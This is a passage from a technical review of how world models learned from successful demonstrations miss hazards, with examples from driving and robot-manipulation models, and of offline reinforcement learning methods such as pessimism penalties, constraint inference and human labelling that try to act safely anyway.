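Both papers use the lemma to split the planner's loss, relative to the best policy, into two parts, the model's error about the best policy and its error about the policy the planner chose. In the lava grid, the first error is zero and the second is 0.922. Expert demonstrations keep the first error small, but they don't limit the second unless the planner happens to choose a policy close to the expert's.

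Training measures the model's error on the recorded data, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, while the lemma needs the error where the new policy goes. The coverage ratio from the first section connects the two. Theorists call it the *concentrability coefficient*, and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a policy $\pi$ and a data distribution $\mu$ as the smallest number $C^\pi$ that satisfies

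$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The average error under $\pi$ is at most $C^\pi$ times the average error on the data. (This also holds with visits counted in the real world, because the lemma is symmetric between the model and reality.) If $C^\pi$ is 5 and the average error on the data is 0.001, the average error under $\pi$ is at most 0.005. For the shortcut, $C^\pi$ is infinite, so even zero training error gives no guarantee.

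The ratio for the best policy, by contrast, is close to 1, because the expert's route is the best one in this grid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a finite ratio for the best policy is enough for some offline method to find a nearly optimal policy, and that the data needed grows in proportion to the ratio. The recordings therefore contain enough information to act well, even though they don't reveal what lava does. Cloning can use that information, and so can a planner that penalises poorly supported actions, but not a planner that treats every prediction as accurate.

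### How much safety a clean record implies

A long record without accidents is still evidence that the hazard rate is low. Suppose a hazard occurs in a fraction $p$ of transitions. The probability that $n$ independent transitions contain no hazard is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. So after $n$ transitions without a hazard, the hazard rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or about one in 27,000 for 80,000 transitions.

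The steps within a run are not independent, so it is safer to count whole runs. On one of the robot tasks that Xu and colleagues used, an already trained policy had no failures in 800 runs, which gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the chance of failure per run. They caution that observing no failures does not mean the chance of failure is zero.

The limit applies only to the behaviour that produced the record. If $h(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ causes harm in state $s$, the rate that the record constrains is

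$$p = \sum_{s,a} d^{E}(s,a)\, h(s,a),$$

where $d^{E}$ is the expert's visitation distribution. For the step into lava, $h$ is 1 and $d^{E}$ is 0, so an action that is certain to kill adds nothing to $p$. For a different policy with concentrability coefficient $C$, the limit becomes about $3C/n$. With 80,000 transitions and $C = 10$, that is still below 0.04%, but for the shortcut there is no limit.

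The calculation also assumes that nobody removed the failed runs. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) describes an 8 by 8 grid where the expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps, partly because 20% of moves go in a random direction. None of the 10,000 demonstrations in its example enters that area. An unselected sample would have included roughly 2,500 that did, so this set apparently contains only successes. Applying the $3/n$ rule to it would put the risk at less than 0.03% per run.

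### Absent, rare and unlabelled hazards

Whether more demonstrations would help depends on why the hazard is missing from the model. In the lava grid, the expert never takes the fatal step, so the hazard is absent from the data, and more runs by the same expert cannot add it.

A hazard that is merely rare will eventually appear in the recordings. Suppose the floor just north of the lava is slippery, and the expert slides into the lava once in every 100 runs. The chance of seeing no slide in 300 runs is about 5%, so a few hundred recordings will probably include one. If the model treats all lava squares alike, that accident also corrects its prediction for the shortcut, whereas a table of counts would be updated only for the square where the slide happened. Estimating the risk accurately takes many more runs, each with some chance of a real accident. The expert's mistakes are also useful only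 if the people who prepare the data keep them.

Even a small risk can justify waiting for more data. The worst case that Lobel and Parr construct is equivalent to a world that gives a reward of 1 per step but has a small chance at each step of trapping the agent in a state with no reward. With a 1% chance and a discount factor of 0.98, the true value is about 33.6, but a model that leaves out this risk predicts 50.

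A hazard can also be present but unlabelled, so that the agent can predict what will happen but has no sign that it is bad. In Zhou and Li's grid, for example, the agent already knows how its actions move it and uses the demonstrations only to infer the reward. From the 10,000 successful runs, it learned that the goal was valuable but treated the unsafe squares like other low-reward squares. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering the unsafe area, more than three times the expert's. The language model that Six and colleagues tested without rewards or episode endings also had no sign of which outcomes were bad, even though it could predict them.

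More unlabeled recordings would not solve this problem, because the movements were already known. Zhou and Li solved it in their example by adding a written safety requirement and a program that checked each candidate policy against it. Whenever a policy failed, the program gave the learner examples of unsafe runs to avoid. With a permitted risk of 20%, the final policy had a 19.0% chance of entering the unsafe area.

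## Missed hazards in driving and robot world models

The lava hazard was a single rule, and anyone reading the program could see it was missing. World models for cars and robot arms are usually neural networks that predict video, so their omissions are harder to find. Researchers test for these omissions by giving a model the start of an event that ended badly, or an action that fails in reality, and checking whether it predicts the bad outcome.

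### Crashes half a second away

Public driving datasets contain almost no collisions, because crashes are rare and the drivers of the recording vehicles resolve most conflicts before they become crashes. The datasets do include dangerous moments, but these nearly always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured how this affects Vista and GEM, two models that predict what a car's front camera will see.

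The researchers chose 100 dashcam recordings in which the car with the camera was in a collision. They gave each model the car's recorded path and a single frame from shortly before the impact, but no information about how anyone else would move. The model generated a video of about four seconds, and annotators who did not know which model had made it judged whether it showed a collision. When the video started half a second before the impact, Vista showed a collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. The rates were lower when the video started earlier, up to two seconds before the impact. Predicting no collision might be reasonable at two seconds, because another driver could still brake, but half a second leaves little time for any other outcome.

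Most often, the predicted car left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping in time. In other videos, the gap stopped closing because the other vehicle matched the car's speed or the scene froze. These two outcomes made up nearly two-thirds of all scenes for both models. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. One recording shows a van crossing the car's path just before a side collision. Vista predicted that the van would disappear, and GEM predicted that the car would stop. GEM's error is particularly bad for planning, because a planner evaluating what happens if the car keeps going gets a prediction in which the car brakes.

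The researchers then trained what they call a neutral world model on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, 6,194 of which show crashes. They gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, because these are small but matter most in a crash. This model showed a collision in 86% of the accident scenes at half a second.

Although the neutral model was trained on so many crashes, it did not predict them everywhere. On 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection, it predicted a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, no model predicted one in more than 1%. The neutral model is therefore responding to more than the look of accident footage. A false-alarm rate of 8% would still be far too high on a real road, where a car passes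 through thousands of uneventful four-second stretches.

The accident videos may not explain all of the jump to 86%. The neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in other ways, and the researchers did not report results for the same model trained without accidents. The test inputs may also reveal the crash. Each model receives the car's path as four points, and in the half-second test all four come after the impact. A model trained on thousands of crashes could infer one from a sudden stop in the path.

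### Choosing between two trajectories

The paper's planning tests avoid that leak, because the models compare proposed paths rather than paths recorded during a crash. One test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned driving on recorded scenes. The researchers selected 200 scenes in which one of two driving policies produced a plan that scored above 0.9 out of 1 and the other produced a plan that scored below 0.2. The world model predicted a video for each plan, a fixed formula rated the videos for safety, progress and comfort, and the system chose the plan with the higher rating.

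Plans chosen with Vista scored 0.637 on average, and plans chosen with the neutral model scored 0.783. Always choosing the better plan would have scored 0.959. These averages imply that Vista picked the better plan in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral model in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

In a real-world test, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a van six times. From each crossing they took five moments before the dummy began to move into the road and five after. At each moment the world model had to support either continuing or braking, and the human driver's action counted as the correct answer.

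| Choice of action | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Continues before the crossing | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Brakes during the crossing | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model made three errors, each time braking early at the last moment before the dummy moved. Vista's errors meant continuing to drive towards a pedestrian. In one of its videos, the dummy stayed at a nearly constant distance from the van even though the van was supposed to be moving forward.

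Such a miss distorts the ratings in two ways, because the formula deducts points for a predicted collision and also uses the model's own prediction to determine whether the situation calls for giving way. If the video shows no conflict, continuing keeps its full safety rating and braking loses points for slow progress. At one moment, the formula rated continuing 0.75 and braking 0.59 using Vista's videos, but 0.06 and 0.98 using the neutral model's videos.

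These trials are a limited test. The van was moving at only about 2 to 4 metres per second, and the 30 decisions in each row come from the same six crossings. The model also made its choices from recordings. It takes 23 seconds to generate a four-second video, so it could not have driven the van.

### Adding bad driving from a simulator

Accident videos are hard to collect for every mistake a planner might consider, but a simulator can produce those mistakes without hurting anyone. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined about 4 million clips of real driving from online videos and 85,000 from NAVSIM with 88,000 clips from the CARLA driving simulator.

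In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent program drives the car for one second, and the car then performs a randomly chosen manoeuvre for four seconds. It may turn, force its way into another lane, or, with its brakes disabled, accelerate at full throttle towards the vehicle ahead. Because the program drives competently at first, the bad action begins in an ordinary traffic situation, which is also where a planner would have to evaluate it.

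The researchers wanted to keep the model from predicting reckless driving by itself. During training, they hid the car's future path for half of the NAVSIM clips, so that the model also learned what normally happens next. They never hid the path for CARLA clips, so the model always saw a dangerous outcome together with the action that led to it.

To measure the benefit, they trained the model, called ReSim, with and without the CARLA clips. One test used recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo that were not in the training data. A separate program estimated the car's path from each predicted video and compared it with the requested path. The average difference was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the simulated clips, and 0.86 for ReSim with them. Since the same program gives a difference of 0.58 even on real video, the simulated clips removed about half of the error that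 better predictions could remove.

The requested paths in that test were ordinary. For reckless paths, 15 people compared videos from Vista and the two versions of ReSim. They most often preferred the ReSim version trained with simulated data, both for realism and for following the path.

Yang and colleagues also used the model to choose between two policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded. A second network, trained on safe and dangerous driving in CARLA, scored the predicted videos. The chosen plans averaged 69.7 out of 100 without the simulated clips and 74.1 with them. Choosing with Vista gave 59.2, worse than averaging the two policies' plans (66.8). Always choosing the better plan would have given 94.2.

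This comparison changes only the training data, so it isolates the effect of adding bad driving better than the comparison between the neutral model and Vista does. The benefit is modest, and ReSim still scores about 20 points below a perfect choice. Neither the path test nor the selection test counts missed collisions directly, so ReSim could follow dangerous paths more accurately and still get some of their consequences wrong. In some of its videos, for example, the car wrongly crosses a parapet.

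### Measuring optimism in robot models

Robot datasets also consist mainly of successes, because researchers often discard failed attempts. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define optimism bias as a probability:

$$\text{optimism bias} = \Pr(\text{the model predicts success} \mid \text{the action fails in reality}).$$

The bias ranges from 0, for a model that predicts every failure, to 1, for a model that always predicts success. The benchmark reports one minus the bias, called failure preservation, so a higher score is better.

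The researchers create failing actions by altering the commands from a recorded task in one of six ways. They weaken the grip, open the hand while the robot is carrying the object, open it slightly too early, shake the arms during contact, tilt the wrists, or make the arm overshoot. The model predicts one video from the original commands and another from the altered ones, both starting from the same image. Models that take instructions in words are given a sentence describing the mistake instead of altered commands. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then compares late frames from the two videos. If the object ends up in the same place in both, the benchmark counts the prediction as optimistic.

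Across 12 model configurations, failure preservation ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. Further training on recordings of a humanoid robot succeeding at tasks made DreamDojo, a robot world model, much better at predicting success but no better at predicting failure. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the share of normal tasks completed in the predicted videos rose from 14% to 92%, while failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The 14-billion-parameter version made a similar gain on normal tasks, but its failure preservation stayed at 12.8%.

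The exact scores are less reliable. They are consistent with a test set of about 39 cases, which would mean that the smaller model went from preserving 19 failures to preserving 9. MiraBench also treats every altered command as one that would fail, without executing any of them. When Xu and colleagues executed similar alterations in a simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. When they weakened the grip, none of 56 attempts failed at severity 0.4, but 40 of 56 failed at severity 0.6. MiraBench uses severity 0.5, but on a different robot, so the scales may not correspond.

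The scoring can also reward a poor model. It compares the altered prediction with the model's own normal prediction, so a model that generates erratic videos may appear to have recognised a failure. The smaller DreamDojo completed only 14% of normal tasks before the extra training, and some of its original 48.7% may have come from erratic differences between its predictions. The top scorer, the video model Wan 2.1, had poor visual quality and physical plausibility in a pilot study, and MiraBench warns against taking a low measured bias in such a model as evidence of reliability.

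### Executing the altered demonstrations

Xu and colleagues use the same kinds of alteration both to test a model and to repair it. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration and changes the commands from some point onwards, at several levels of severity. They run each altered version on a robot or in a simulator to see what really happens. They then add both the failures and the runs that still succeed to the original training data, and train the model further with its usual architecture and objective.

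The main experiment used Cosmos Policy, a network that outputs a robot's actions, predicts future images and estimates the value of an action sequence. A value above 0.5 counts as predicting success. From 27 demonstrations in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, CureWM produced 242 failures and 580 successes for training. The official data already included 300 failed runs among 2,000, but the model predicted success for 80% of the failures in the test, so having some failures in the data is not enough. As Proposition 1 implies, a model can fit a recorded failure without learning that another action in the same situation would have succeeded.

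The table compares CureWM with further training on the official data alone, after the same number of steps. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. False alarms are successful sequences that the model predicts will fail.

| Task set | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
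| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Before the repair, the model gave failing and successful actions on LIBERO-Goal nearly the same average value, 0.602 and 0.605. CureWM halved the value of failing actions to 0.300 and lowered that of successful actions only slightly, to 0.582. Part of the improvement carried over to two of the other three sets, though none of the three contributed altered demonstrations to training.

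The 30.2% comes from the primary model, the best of four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. The improvement also varied by type of mistake. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip and from 0.41 to 0.72 for a tilted wrist, but it did not improve for a shaking arm. False alarms for the tilted wrist also nearly doubled, to 68%.

The test also stays close to the training data. It uses the same six kinds of alteration, and only 53 of its 484 failures come from demonstrations absent from the official data. When the researchers left one kind of mistake out of training, the model improved on some of the omitted kinds and got worse on others.

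The CureWM repair was also tested on a physical robot arm that picks up and places a cup, using a video model called Ctrl-World. A prediction counted as optimistic if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. After training on successes alone, the model was optimistic about 27 of 30 failing sequences. CureWM reduced this to 10 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.90. In a blind test on 15 of these failures, a majority of the three volunteers judged that the unrepaired model's prediction showed success in 8 cases, compared with none for the repaired model.

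CureWM had more varied training data than the comparison model in this experiment, with 145 recordings against 31. When only CureWM's 24 successful altered runs were added to the comparison model's training data, its predictions were still too optimistic for all 15 failures in the first round of tests, so the failed runs probably mattered. Repairing the cup task did not help with picking up a cube, which improved only after training on failures with the cube.

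### When lower optimism is only gloom

A model that always predicts failure has an optimism bias of zero, so a low bias alone doesn't show that a model predicts well. On LIBERO-10, both models in the table wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but they also predicted failure for 99% of successes.

Wrong training labels can cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues tried labelling every altered demonstration as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. Optimism about the failures in the training data fell to 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%, but the average value of successful actions in the training data also fell sharply, to 0.147. On new examples, the gap between the values of successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. Most of the altered commands did not fail, so it is worth executing them to label them correctly.

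The researchers next tested whether ordinary failures would work as well as altered demonstrations. They ran the existing policy 8,000 times and collected 238 failures, most of them on two tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 altered demonstrations that failed. Both models were trained with the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful replays and the same number of steps.

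| Failures added to the official data | Optimism | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Ordinary policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Failed alterations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The ordinary failures reduced optimism by 12 percentage points, but mainly by lowering the values the model assigned to successes and failures alike. The altered demonstrations lowered the values of failures and hardly changed those of successes.

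Altered demonstrations may work better because they follow a successful run until the mistake, which makes it easier to learn what caused the failure. Of the 140 ordinary failures, 69 had a successful run from the same starting position, but the two runs always differed from the first action onward. But the comparison also favours the altered demonstrations because the test failures came from the same six kinds of mistake. A test of ordinary policy failures might have produced a smaller difference or even reversed it. The result does not show that a robot's own failures are useless for training.

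### Better prediction without better control

Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. Across the four LIBERO sets, the released Cosmos Policy completed 98.65% of tasks. Further training on the official data lowered this to 96.80%, and CureWM lowered it to 96.55%. LIBERO left little room for improvement, but the same problem appeared more clearly in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

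| Training in RoboCasa | AUROC | Drawer opened | Double door closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.634 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping alterations | 0.674 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Grasping alterations, without learning the failed actions | 0.662 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasping, drawer and door alterations | 0.839 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

All three retrained models had the same number of training steps. The model that detected failures best still opened fewer drawers and closed fewer doors than the released model.

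Part of the explanation is that Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions. When it trains on a failed run, it learns both to predict the failure and to reproduce the run's actions. To test this, Xu and colleagues stopped training the network to imitate the failed actions. Success with the door returned to 30 of 30, but success with the drawer rose only from 17 to 20. Training on the grasping alterations for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 also recovered most of the loss, bringing successes to 26 with the drawer and 29 with the door.

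A more accurate value estimate also helps only if it changes which action the robot takes. The researchers tried sampling several actions and executing the one with the highest predicted value, but found no clear benefit. One possible reason is that a competent policy suggests fairly similar actions, while the model had learned to recognise large, deliberate mistakes. Conditions in the driving tests were much more favourable, because separate policies proposed the plans, so retraining the world model could not damage them, and the researchers had selected scenes with one good plan and one bad one.

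### Can broad pretraining supply the failures?

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence for robot control. Its world model, Prophet, trains on large, varied collections of robot recordings, then adapts to a new robot or scene from a few examples. The researchers train a policy inside Prophet's predicted videos, using a vision-language model to score each attempt. They report that success rates rose by 5–17% on public benchmarks and 24–30% on real robots.

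These gains suggest that Prophet does not always predict success. The training method compares the scores of attempts within a group, so the policy learns nothing from a group with identical scores. Some of the policy's worse actions must have led to visibly worse videos, and the differences must have been accurate enough to help on real robots.

This is indirect evidence about optimism bias, because a policy can improve even if its simulator misses many failures. Zhang and colleagues also introduce a measure that compares the motion in predicted and real videos, but the motion can match closely even when the outcome is wrong, such as when a grasp narrowly misses.

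Broad pretraining may help by showing the model slips, drops and missed grasps that a small set of polished demonstrations leaves out, but it is not a dependable safeguard. DreamDojo was also pretrained broadly, on large amounts of human video, and its larger version preserved only 12.8% of failures even before the extra training on successes.

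## Acting safely on demonstrations alone

The accident videos and altered demonstrations in the previous section repaired world models by adding failures to the training data. Often no such data exist, and the agent cannot gather any before it starts work. It must then act on a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly but may still be wrong about hazards such as lava. Every method for doing this safely adds something the demonstrations lack, such as a rule for handling unfamiliar actions or a person's judgement of what is dangerous.

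### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

*Pessimism* means treating outcomes that the data do not support as bad. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, build it into the reward. Their agent learns from imagined runs in which each action earns

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model might be about that action and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

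Under the faulty model of the lava grid, the shortcut is worth 0.922 and the expert's route is worth 0.851. Suppose $u$ is nonzero only at the step into the lava. That step comes second, so discounting multiplies its penalty by 0.98. The agent switches to the expert's route once $\lambda u$ exceeds about 0.073.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It treats a state-action pair as known if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be close to the true ones, and as unknown otherwise. In the model used for planning, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. With $\kappa = 1$, the lava shortcut is worth about $-48$. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the halt but gives zero reward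 afterwards. That would be enough in the lava grid, because the shortcut would then have its true value of zero.

Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That may suit a robot that can stumble and recover, but not an agent that cannot recover from a single step into lava.

Neither rule can distinguish a hazard from an opportunity. If the lava in the same grid were replaced with a harmless red carpet, an expert might still walk around it out of habit. A pessimistic agent would do the same and give up 0.071 in value. An agent that crossed would gain 0.071 on carpet but lose 0.851 on lava. If the agent can't tell from the recordings which world it is in, no method can choose correctly in both.

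Kidambi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They construct problems in which any policy learned only from the recordings falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the time the best policy spends outside the recorded data. MOReL's guarantee matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor, so no other offline method can do much better in the worst case.

### The best policy the data cover

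Pessimism can guarantee a result close to the best policy that stays within well-understood territory. For MOPO, the true value of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge \max_\pi \big\{ V^\pi - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \big\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. The uncertainty along the expert's route in the lava grid is zero, so the learned policy must be worth at least 0.851. A safe but untried shortcut has a large $\epsilon_u$, so the theorem says little about whether the agent will find it.

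*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* relates this kind of guarantee to the amount of data. Its method subtracts a margin of error from each estimated value and then chooses the action with the highest result. Let $C^*$ be the concentrability coefficient of the best policy, which is 1 for pure expert data. With $N$ transitions, the method's shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

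$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts this bound by a factor of ten. If $C^*$ is within about $1/N$ of 1, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ instead, so the same increase cuts it by a factor of a hundred. The method does not need to know $C^*$ in advance.

Copying can still be better when the data are close to expert quality. The same paper analyses a single-state problem in which the agent only has to pick the best of several actions. If the recorded policy picks the best action more than half the time, the error from copying its most frequent choice falls exponentially with $N$. The guaranteed bound on the pessimistic method's error falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

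Experiments show a similar pattern. One standard data set for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, mixes runs by a fully trained policy with runs by a weaker one. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, behaviour cloning scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. The algorithm that MOPO builds on, which has no penalty, scored 56.0, although its results varied widely between runs. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, scored 108.7, so pessimism doesn't rule out good results on this data. On the equivalent data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, MOPO's penalty raised the average score from 9.7 to 63.3.

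### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

MOPO's guarantee requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, including those nobody has tried. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate is not guaranteed to meet this requirement. They train several networks, each of which predicts a next state and a level of random noise, and set $u$ to the highest noise level any of them predicts. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and treat a state-action pair as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold.

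Both estimates can miss the lava. In the recordings, every step moves the agent exactly one square, so the networks learn a simple rule with almost no noise. If they ignore the colour of the floor, they all apply this rule to lava and agree. The penalty is then close to zero and the shortcut is again worth about 0.922. A larger $\lambda$ hardly helps, because it multiplies a number near zero. The networks' predictions might instead differ on the unfamiliar colour, which would protect the agent, but nothing in their training ensures this.

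Counting visits would be safer because the step into lava has a count of zero. But so does every step onto ordinary floor that the expert never crossed. A method that generalises more can use more shortcuts, but it also depends more on generalising correctly about danger.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) tested the penalty on two walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its world model, RWM-U, makes five predictions of each next observation and uses the variance between them as $u$. The policy trains on imagined runs of 100 steps. In a test on ANYmal D, the variance rose with the model's actual error as the model predicted further ahead.

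The results depended heavily on the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in imagination, but the robots collided with things or could not walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 produced stable walking. Imagined reward was therefore a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$. Li and colleagues found the setting that worked by running the policies outside the model, which a designer restricted to recordings could not do.

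They also varied the mixture of simulated and real data for ANYmal D, keeping the total at one million transitions:

| Simulated | Real | Performance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. Some real data helped because a simulator never matches the robot exactly. Scores fell with more real data, which Li and colleagues attribute to a lack of risky but informative behaviour, such as failures. The simulated data came from various stages of a policy's training, so it probably included many poor attempts. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence for offline learning from varied data, but not for learning from expert demonstrations alone.

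### Allowing actions only in familiar conditions

If a state consists of a few named facts, a planner can avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider problems where each action has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before it can succeed, and *effects*, facts that it changes. Their learner sees only successful runs. It assumes that everything that was true every time an action succeeded is a precondition of that action:

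$$\text{pre}(a) = \bigcap_{\text{recorded uses of } a} s,$$

where each $s$ is the set of facts that held just before the action.

Stern and Juba illustrate this with a truck, a package and three places, A, B and C. In the first recording, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. The learned preconditions for driving from A to B are that the truck is at A and the package is at B. The second condition is unnecessary, but a single recording cannot show that. If the package were at C, the planner would rule out driving from A to B, even though the drive would succeed.

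Suppose another recording shows the truck making the same drive with the package already on board. The only fact common to both recordings is that the truck is at A, so the planner will now allow the drive wherever the package is. It still has no action for driving from A to C, because neither recording includes that drive.

Plans made this way cannot fail if the assumptions hold. A true precondition must have held in every successful use of an action, so it is always in the learned set. The action's effects are also predictable. If the action never changed a fact in the recordings, either it has no effect on that fact or it sets the fact to a value the fact already had each time. In the second case, the learned preconditions include that value, so predicting no change is correct either way.

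In the lava grid, if each move between neighbouring squares is a separate action, no plan could enter the lava or cross untried safe floor, because no recording includes those moves. The proof also assumes that each action always has the same effects and that the recordings show every relevant fact, so it would not cover a slippery floor or a hazard the agent cannot see.

Stern and Juba calculate how many recordings are enough to make lost tasks rare. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of variables in the state and $d$ the largest number of values that a variable can take. With probability $1-\delta$, the planner fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new solvable tasks if the number of recordings is at least

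$$\frac{2|A| \ln d}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right).$$

The truck example has two variables with at most four values each, and 12 actions (counting only drives between different places). For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 7,300 recordings. This is a very conservative estimate for a world with only 12 possible states, but the number grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of actions. The new tasks must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A planner that learned only from deliveries to C might never be able to deliver to A.

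### Inferring a hazard from a detour

In the lava grid, the expert took eight steps when four would have been enough. If the expert wanted to reach the goal quickly, something probably blocks the shorter route. Pessimistic methods don't use this clue. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* develops the idea by looking for the constraints that make the expert's choices most probable.

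Of three routes to the goal, the straight one takes four steps, one a row further north takes six, and the expert's takes eight. The lava blocks the first two. Suppose the expert prefers shorter routes but does not always choose the shortest, so each extra step halves a route's probability. The table gives the probability of the expert's route under three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | One run | Three runs |
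|---|---|---|
| Nothing is blocked | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| Only the four-step route is blocked | 20% | 0.8% |
| Both shorter routes are blocked | 100% | 100% |

Three demonstrations are already strong evidence that both shorter routes are blocked, although the expert never touched the lava in any of them. The obstacle could still be in any of the three columns between the start and the goal. The method could also infer too many constraints. In a full grid with other routes of equal length, blocking every square that the expert never visited would make the recordings even more probable. The method therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints.

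The inference depends on knowing the expert's goal, the penalty for each step and how actions normally work. If the expert went north to collect a coin, the same detour would not be evidence of lava. The inference also requires an expert who knew about the shortcut and tends to choose efficient routes. It finds only hazards that the expert took a less efficient route to avoid, so it would miss a pool of lava in a far corner that had no effect on the expert's route.

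A written safety requirement, like the one Zhou and Li added in their grid example, does not depend on such traces. When they allowed a 5% risk, their program produced a policy with a 4.2% chance of entering the unsafe area, well below the expert's own risk. Calculating that risk, however, required knowing which squares were unsafe and how the agent moved.

### Separating the car from the traffic

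A designer may know enough about how the world is organised to work out the results of actions that nobody recorded. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, assume that a car's actions affect only the car. Their world model therefore uses a small model of the car to predict how it responds to steering, throttle and brakes, and replays everything else exactly as recorded.

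For each recorded moment, the system calculates the value of 28 driving actions from many positions, speeds and headings. It works backwards from the end of the recording, so each value includes what happens afterwards. It can evaluate swerving towards another car even if no recorded driver did so, because the swerving car obeys the same physics and the other car's path is already recorded. A replayed vehicle also cannot fade from view or slow down to avoid a crash, as vehicles did in the videos from Vista and GEM. The system then trains a network to choose high-value actions from camera images.

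In the CARLA driving simulator, this policy scored 31.4 on a public leaderboard, compared with 25.0 for the previous leader, which had used 40 times as much data. In another test, with dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, it completed 74% of routes, while a leading imitation method completed 53%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption is false, since other drivers do react. If the imagined car brakes suddenly, the replayed car behind it does not slow down. If the imagined car pulls out in front of another, that driver does not make room. The policy still drove well among simulated vehicles that did react.

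The method also uses more than demonstrations. The car model learned from 2,400 frames of random driving, which covered the full range of steering and throttle. The researchers wrote the reward using lane maps and the positions of other road users. It rewards stopping near other traffic, so the system did not have to learn that getting too close is dangerous.

### Asking people about imagined runs

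People may recognise danger when they see it, even if nobody can specify it beforehand. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which the world model generates imagined runs and a person labels their steps as good, unsafe or neutral. A second model learns to predict these labels, and the planner uses its predictions as the reward.

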